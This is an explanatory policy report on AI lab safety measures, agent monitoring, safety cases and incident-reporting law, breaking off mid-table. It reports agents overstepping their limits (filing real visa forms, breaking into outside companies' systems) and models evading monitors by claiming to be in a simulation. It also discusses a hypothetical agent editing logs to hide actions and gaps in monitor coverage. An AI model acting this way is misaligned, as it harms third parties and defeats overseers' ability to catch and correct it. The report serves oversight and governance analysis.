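# How AI labs' safety measures are connected to regulators, other labs and deployed products

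## What counts as a local safety measure, and who has authority over AI labs?

A small number of companies, which lawmakers call frontier developers and most people call labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab takes safety measures, which are steps to make harm from its AI less likely or less severe. It tests models for dangerous abilities, trains them to refuse some requests, monitors what they do and sets rules for when work must stop. Most of these measures start out local, meaning they apply only within one lab, team or product. Whether they benefit anyone else depends on the lab's links to the outside world, which include disclosure laws, incident reports, whistleblowers, outside testers, regulators and contracts with customers. As of December 2026, many of these links are new, several are voluntary, and the public bodies involved have very unequal powers.

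### Models, agents and where they run

A model is the core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "foundation model" for a model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can be used in many applications, and "frontier model" for the most capable of these.

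An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and permission to use them throughout a multi-step task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) adds to its definition that people intervene relatively little while the agent works. This makes agents useful, but it also causes most of the problems in this subject, because an agent can act before anyone has read what it was about to do.

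An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Release means giving customers access to the model through an app or a paid API, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Between training and release, the lab often uses the model for its own work, frequently with fewer safeguards than customers will get. This is called internal deployment. A law that applies only to released products doesn't cover internal deployment or evaluations before release, though an agent with access to the open internet can do damage during an evaluation as easily as after release.

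### One monitor and three outsiders

Suppose a lab runs a monitor over its own AI agents. While an agent writes code, the monitor (usually a second AI model) reads each command and flags any that falls outside the task. Staff review each flag and may halt the agent. Suppose also that the monitor catches nine in ten attempts to reach a computer the agent should not access.

So far, the monitor has made only the lab safer. To make use of it, a regulator would have to know that the monitor exists and how often it misses, be able to check that figure, and have the power to expect something comparable from other labs. A rival lab does not need that power, but it needs far more detail, including the versions that failed, to build its own monitor. A bank that has bought access to the same model to answer its customers quite possibly did not get the monitor, though it may assume it did. The monitor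 reads the lab's logs, and the bank's agent runs on the bank's systems. The bank benefits only if the lab supplies the monitor with the model, or states clearly that it does not, so that the bank knows to build one.

For all three of them the same things have to happen, in the same order:

1. The lab notices something and records it.
2. A channel carries the record out of the lab.
3. Someone receives it who has the power to act on it or the know-how to use it.
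4. That recipient acts.
5. Practice changes somewhere other than in the lab where it began.

Lessons from failures spread the same way. If the monitor misses an intrusion, the record of the miss is at least as useful to outsiders as the record of its catches, because other labs' monitors may miss the same kind of intrusion. But the lab has less reason to share it, since a failed measure may bring a lawsuit rather than good publicity.

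*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces one failure from a lab's test to the government's response. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), then declared that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published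 voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

The lab noticed, and a channel carried the news to people with some power. It is much less certain that they acted on it. Agencies do not usually draft joint guidance quickly, so the practices were probably under way before the task force met. It is also unclear whether any other lab now tests its agents differently.

The case also depended on Anthropic's decision to come forward. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the firms' agents had breached. Several places already had mandatory reporting rules, but OpenAI's agents could break into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face without crossing California's reporting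 threshold. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could easily have caused an incident but didn't.

### Who can do what

An oversight authority is a public body that can do at least one of five things: receive information about a lab's AI, demand that information, test the models, order changes or impose penalties. The table shows these powers as of December 2026. "By consent" means that the lab may refuse, and a question mark means that the power is unconfirmed.

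| Authority | Receive reports | Demand information | Test models | Order changes | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Yes | Only the filings that state law prescribes | No | No | No |
| California Attorney General | Tips from employees and the public | Yes, in an investigation | No | Through a court | Through a court |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | ? | No | ? | Through a court, from 2027 |
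| Illinois | Probably, on California's model | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the European Commission |
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | By consent | No | By consent | No | No |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | By consent; process still in design | No | No | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Complaints; labs have no duty to report | Yes | No | Yes, after a case | Mainly for breach of an earlier order or rule |
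| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | By consent | No | By consent | No | No |

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), AI labs report incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, and the Attorney General takes violators to court. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty for a single violation would be less than 0.2% of their revenue for the year. The state cannot immediately stop a dangerous model. A proposal of November 2026 would create that power, but the legislature would first have to pass it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

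New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026.

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any body in the table. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can require documents, evaluate a model itself and call for a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there is very little record of how they work in practice.

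*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal statute or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The FTC has some authority over AI labs because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel a company to hand over documents. That ban covers false claims about a product's safeguards fairly well, but it is harder to apply to an agent that misbehaves inside a lab and injures no consumer.

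CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards centre, evaluates advanced models and takes part in the administration's scheme for testing them before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The White House announced in August that this voluntary scheme was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it prominence and money. AP puts its yearly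 allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Delo gives $15 million against almost $90 million.

The Super Intelligence Force is harder to classify, because its leader's language is stronger than its powers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and in October he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk (2026) reported. The task force coordinates agencies and makes recommendations. It has 120 days to report to the president, until February 2027, and its charter reportedly covers whether labs should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Until Congress or an agency creates such a duty, a lab that ignores the task force breaks no reporting law, although the administration has other ways to put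 pressure on the lab and may well use them.

In the table, legal power and technical expertise mostly belong to different bodies. UK AISI and CAISSI have staff who can analyze a model in detail, but neither can require a lab to give them access. California's Attorney General can sue but has no laboratory. Delo describes a similar split in China, where government agencies have broad power over technology companies but some lack technical capacity, and many of the best specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. The EU AI Office is the only body listed that has the full set of legal powers, and it still needs staff who can use them. In the monitor example, the office best able to judge a claimed catch rate of nine in ten can seldom act if the result is bad.

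### Trust but verify

California's arrangement comes from a theory, called "trust but verify", of how to regulate a technology that the regulator does not yet understand. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to help the state find an approach. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025. It proposed that companies publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers set, and that independent parties check the claims. Whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events would provide information that the companies left out.

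*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the fuller case. If policymakers write detailed rules now, they may entrench practices that turn out not to work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave the public open to serious harm. Labs also hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 is meant to resolve this dilemma by producing evidence. Each large lab writes a safety framework, a public document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The lab must then follow the framework and disclose the basis for it. The government checks the lab's claims and uses what it learns to write better rules later. Under this scheme, the lab in the example designs its monitor as it sees fit, and the state's role is to check whether the monitor runs and does what the lab claims.

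The objection is that labs end up writing the rules that govern them. A lab that may choose its own commitments can choose easy ones that it is unlikely to break. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation, adds that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance even with the commitments labs do make. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. The bill's history supports the objection. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents: they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a power of the Attorney General to issue regulations. Two of these three changes weakened verification, while labs kept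 their freedom to choose their own commitments.

Defenders can fairly reply that a state office probably couldn't specify a good agent monitor today, and that a bad specification might be worse than none, since labs would build to it. Publication also puts some pressure on labs, because customers and journalists can compare a thin framework with a thorough one. But these points concern only how a safety measure should work. How well it has to work is a separate decision, and engineering skill gives a lab no special claim to make it. For example, a lab can know best how to build the monitor while someone else decides that missing one intrusion in ten is too many.

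California has begun to move in that direction. Newsom has signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. The recommendations he released in November 2026 go further, proposing that the state take over setting baseline standards from the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. None of this is binding yet. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers, who do not defend SB 53 as a finished design, say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

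Both camps face the practical difficulty of finding people to do the verifying. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the 2026 one, has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, another Carnegie writer, is now at Cal OES, and an adviser to the same project has joined OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, and nothing suggests that it was slanted. But their moves suggest that few people know enough to check a lab, and that the labs and the state are hiring from the same small group.

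The federal version of the idea relies much more on trust. Under the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge that President Trump called "morally binding", six technology companies accepted outside reviews and internal controls. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and no statute penalises them for missing a deadline.

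## What must a lab show outsiders about its safety measures?

The auditors that the accord's six signatories have promised to hire can check a claim only if a lab has stated it precisely enough to be wrong. "Our monitor catches nine in ten intrusions" does not meet that standard. Nobody outside the lab can tell from it what counted as an intrusion, who staged the attempts, or whether the monitor runs on all of the lab's agents or only a few. To use the figure, a regulator, rival lab or customer needs five things:

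1. The claim, in terms that someone could test. For example, the monitor flags any attempt by an agent to reach a computer outside its task, before the attempt succeeds.
2. The conditions of the test, including which model made the attempts, how many it made and whether it tried to hide them.
3. The error rates in both directions. Misses let harm through, and false alarms matter because staff who review hundreds of harmless flags a day will start to skim them.
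4. The share of real use that the measure covers.
5. The events that would void the result, such as a new model, a new tool or a change to the monitor.

OpenAI has published a fairly good statement of what its monitoring covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring in August, a month after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the details. Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

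The rule applies to evaluations with tools and to reinforcement learning with tools, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. It covers models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of tools by the more powerful Astra. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

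An outsider learns from this which work has a monitor, how fast staff must react and roughly what a copy would cost, but not the monitors' catch rate. Coverage and catch rate are each of little use without the other.

### From 95% to 48%

Suppose a lab's monitor catches 95% of bad actions in the lab's own tests (all the figures in this example are invented). In real use it catches 80%, because real agents misbehave in ways that the people who designed the tests did not think of. The monitor also runs on only 60% of the lab's workloads. If bad actions are equally common in all workloads, the share that the monitor catches is:

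0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The lab can truthfully publish the 95% figure while more than half of all bad actions go unnoticed. Outsiders also need the breakdown to know which fix to ask for first. Extending the monitor to every workload would raise the share of bad actions caught from 48% to 80%, while restoring its test performance in real use would raise it only to 57%.

It is probably generous to assume that bad actions are equally frequent in workloads with and without a monitor. A team may leave a monitor off where it gets in the way, and agents may have the most freedom in those places. If the 40% of workloads without a monitor produced 70% of the bad actions, the monitor would catch 80% of the other 30%, or 24% of all bad actions.

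Both gaps have occurred in practice. After its Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The classifiers that screen one of its released models for hacking would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But Anthropic had run the evaluations without such safeguards, as is standard when a lab wants to measure a model's full ability, so the classifiers covered none of these incidents.

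A different set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat its actions as having no real consequences. A catch rate measured in tests where agents reason more candidly would not have predicted this failure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI staff of a model trained for long tasks also exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use.

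By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring across "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. This is an improvement in coverage, and the claim about tools is specific enough for an auditor to check. But without a figure in place of "most", outsiders can't multiply coverage by a catch rate to estimate how much the monitoring catches overall.

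### How many tests does a rare failure need?

Some failures are so rare that a tester could easily miss them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs in total, or one in 23,501.

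Suppose that an outside tester wants to see such a failure, and that each run has the same chance p of failing, independently of the rest. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs enough runs to bring that figure down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p ≈ 70,000

A tester who did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing the problem. If none of those runs failed, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is about 70 times the rate Anthropic found.

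A tester learns less than this from real runs, because the runs are not independent. Four of Anthropic's six failed runs came from the same evaluation and hit the same organisation. Counting those four as one failure halves the failure rate, so the tester then needs about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic searched. The failures also depended on a fault in the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet access but did. A tester whose environment was properly sealed could do a million runs without seeing this kind of failure.

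In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is roughly one in 69 million, which looks about 3,000 times lower than the earlier rate even though the failures are almost the same ones. This is probably because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity to fail in this way. A lab could get a flattering rate by choosing what to count, so a rate is of little use unless the lab also states what it counted.

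### How a safety case arranges the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together support it, and gives evidence for each.

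AI labs typically rely on three kinds of argument to show that a model is safe, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In an inability argument, the lab claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, the lab claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that capability. In an alignment argument, the lab claims that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

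The lab with the 48% monitor would be making a control argument. Its main claim might be that no agent in training can do serious damage outside the lab before staff stop it. Three smaller claims would support this: the sandbox (the sealed environment where the agent works) contains the agent, the monitor notices if it gets out, and staff react in time. Once the lab writes 48% under the claim about the monitor, readers can see that the case rests almost entirely on the sandbox and ask for better evidence that it works. They can also ask whether the sandbox and monitor might fail together, for instance because escaped agents tend to end up on systems the monitor doesn't cover.

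In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the safeguards, which fit the example's three kinds of claim fairly well. For containment, a lab should have its own models attack the sandbox and every service models could reach during training, such as a store of saved web pages. For monitoring, it should run a live system that misses little, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses training. For alignment, it should penalise models that cheat on their tasks.

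Other guidelines protect the evidence. OpenAI wants labs to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block progress, because test results are worthless if a model behaves well only when tested. It also wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. If graders reward reassuring reasoning, the model may learn to write it, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. Labs should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which matters a good deal to outside investigators.

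These guidelines are not yet a safety case, which would have to put a figure on "high recall" and describe the tests behind it. They also stop at reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment, so they give the bank that builds on the finished model no argument about its own setting. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the measures would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, they would put labs far ahead of where they were.

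By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It said its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, so a safety case could pass through the whole process without any regulator, rival or customer reading it. It would probably still be a good safety measure, but one internal to OpenAI.

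### What labs must disclose before anything goes wrong

The law requires some disclosure whether or not a lab writes safety cases. California's SB 53 requires three kinds of document from large developers. One is a safety framework, which the lab must publish on its website. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what the framework must describe, including how the lab applies safeguards, how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

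The lab must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Labs can include it in the system card, the report on tests and risks that many already publish with a model. Large developers also send Cal OES unpublished summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

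In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a framework and, for each of their most capable models, a Model Report. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Labs seldom discuss such conditions in public. Of the documents these rules require, the Model Report is the closest to a safety case.

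| Rules | Open to the public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions for trade secrets and security | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, to Cal OES |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Full framework and Model Report, to the AI Office |
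| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety framework, including risk from internal use | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Illinois | Probably as in California; unconfirmed | Probably as in California; unconfirmed |

The most detailed documents go to the fewest readers. There are decent reasons for this, since a full description of a monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But a rival lab or a bank has no right to see the Model Report or the quarterly summaries, and has to rely on a framework and a system card.

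Regulators do not automatically learn much more about internal use. SB 53 and the Code both touch on it, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither specifies what information about it a lab should disclose or make public. A lab could probably satisfy SB 53 by stating that it monitors its agents and regularly reviews the monitoring, without giving a catch rate or a coverage figure. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so the lab in the example might reasonably conclude that the law does not cover a monitor for smaller intrusions.

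In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements. The framework's processes apply to released models and "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, so anyone relying on a promise needs to check which document contains it. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may well be harder to enforce.

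### How much the frameworks promise

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, which first appeared in December 2025, is the most detailed assessment of what these frameworks commit companies to do. The team scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with tentative wording such as "we may" scoring lower than "we will". One researcher initially scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed every score for consistency.

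The scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, and a young industry could not be expected to do well against the standards of nuclear power. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

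Two criteria directly concern disclosure to outsiders. One is about publishing risk assessments, and the other is about stating what information the company will share with peers and government, and who will receive it. The table gives the results for five of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Publishing risk assessments | Sharing with peers and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 90% |
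| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% |

OpenAI got 10% for sharing because its framework mentioned working with government and industry bodies but did not specify what it would share. Anthropic's framework specified who would be told and when. For example, Anthropic committed to notifying a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's existing standard provided. The score for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

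Several of the gaps would stop an outsider from testing a claim. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept. They tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, so a regulator can't find a lab in breach of its limits. Commitments on loss of control, which covers agents acting against their operators' wishes, were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. None of the companies committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

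Some promises also became weaker. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and replaced the names of three internal oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified the changes, so readers can't tell whether they had learned something or lowered their standards. Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a major commitment, to pause on its own if necessary, but the company published extensive reasoning that outsiders could at least dispute.

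That policy appeared in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had finished scoring, so Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also newer than the study. Both leading scores therefore describe documents that the companies have since replaced or supplemented. The newer documents could score higher, because the companies wrote them with legal requirements in mind, or lower, where the companies dropped commitments.

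### What to disclose about internal use

Frameworks describe what labs intend to do, and they give the least detail about internal deployment, where several of the problems of 2026 arose. An April 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues tries to fill that gap with a list of questions for labs to answer. It covers models that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the lab's own research, development or infrastructure. Models that are also on sale are included, because otherwise a lab could leave out a released model that writes most of its training code by arguing that the model is not purely internal.

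The questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They ask, for instance, whether agents usually work without human direction for seconds, hours or days, what share of the lab's computing for running models goes to internal ones, and whether the lab has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. Because answering everything would be costly, the proposal gives priority to four items:

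- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

Charnock and colleagues propose that a lab report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of its models changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in the system card because labs publish system cards only when they release a model, but use models internally all the time. The public would get a high-level account, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details in confidence.

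Reporting sensitive details confidentially answers most of the labs' objections. If a lab published a figure showing that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, rivals might do the same. A detailed public account of a monitor could help a person or a model get past it. Both risks are smaller with a confidential report, but such a report doesn't help rival labs build better monitors.

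The four priorities also have a gap. Only the last involves reporting a number, and that number describes human review. A lab could address all four fully without disclosing its monitor's catch rate or the share of workloads the monitor covers, and without those figures nobody could do the calculation that produced 48%. The longer list comes closer to filling the gap because it includes how the lab has stress-tested its safeguards. A regulator that adopted the short list would benefit from also asking how often the monitor misses what it should catch and which workloads it does not cover.

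### Good writing and good practice

Judging labs by what they disclose can reward good writing over good safeguards. A lab with mediocre safeguards and a well-drafted framework could outscore one with excellent safeguards and a terse framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria test whether a commitment is present, not whether the process behind it works. A lab could therefore earn marks for having a danger threshold even if it had set that threshold far too high.

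A company's score for its promises can differ from what it actually discloses. xAI scored 75% for its promise to publish risk assessments, yet it had released Grok 4 without a system card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. OpenAI scored 10% for saying what it would share with peers and government, but later published its monitoring coverage, its reaction times and its draft guidelines for safety cases. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading labs. Those companies may be better at some things, but promises are also easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger them.

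Rankings also vary with the evidence the assessor reads. In this study, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence than frameworks, Meta scores 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Part of the objection has a good answer. A framework is supposed to let outsiders predict what a lab will do and hold the lab to it, and a vague one fails to do this even if the lab is careful in private. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises can expose a company to legal liability, but reply that the purpose of frameworks is accountability. Charnock and colleagues add that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 leaves a written record that others can later use to check the labs' claims.

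That last argument is too optimistic. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but someone first has to discover that a statement is false, and it is unclear what counts as a violation of a lab's own framework. A lab can also mislead without saying anything false, by publishing the 95% and leaving out the coverage. A more candid rival with an identical monitor would publish 48% and look half as safe. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that pressure to publish may discourage labs from examining their own practices closely, for fear of what they would have to report.

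When labs disclose promises or figures they choose for themselves, a candid lab is likely to look worse than one that drafts well. This is much less of a problem when every lab must report a specified measurement in the same form, because good drafting does little to improve a catch rate. If a regulator asked each lab for its catch rate in real use, the coverage and the test conditions, the candid lab would no longer be at a disadvantage. A lab could still get the numbers wrong or invent them, but evidence could refute them.

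In July Anthropic reported how many runs it had searched and what it had found. It judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. The report was clear but wrong in two important respects, and by September Anthropic had corrected the count and withdrawn that judgement. It had found the missing transcripts only while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was about to investigate the incidents. It had also rerun the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, and concluded that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It released the transcript of the case that concerned it most so that others could test this conclusion.

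## Which failures must be reported, to whom and how quickly?

Anthropic decided for itself what to put in its July report and when to correct it. Reporting rules make some of these decisions for labs by specifying which events they must report, who receives the report, how long they have and when that period starts. Such rules are in force in California and the EU, and will take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. US federal agencies have so far issued only voluntary practices, while the White House has demanded immediate disclosure without a law to back the demand.

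### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a critical safety incident. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, any of four things qualifies:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
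3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Under SB 53, harm counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

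So labs must report stolen weights and loss of control only if somebody gets hurt. Property damage alone can make a catastrophe reportable, but only at an enormous scale. Deception can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. One odd result is that a lab must report a loss of control that sprains one person's wrist, but probably not an agent that does $900 million of damage to other companies' computers without hurting anyone, unless the agent also deceived the lab.

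Deception is therefore the only part of the definition that can cover a warning sign before anyone is harmed. Suppose an agent edits the log its monitor reads to hide a forbidden connection from staff. If the agent was doing an ordinary coding task, the exception for evaluations doesn't apply, but the lab must still decide whether the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Competent engineers could disagree about that, and the company that would have to file the report decides first.

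According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added "death or bodily injury" as a condition in the parts on model weights and loss of control. New York also narrowed its rule. The original bill, in the New York State Senate's copy, covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. The final text has the same four parts as California's (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states had drafts that might well have covered an agent breaking into another company, but dropped them before any lab had to comply.

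Illinois followed them in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition.

### When the clock starts

In all three states, the reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The recipients and deadlines differ by state.

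| Rules | Recipient | Usual time limit | The clock starts when the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has |
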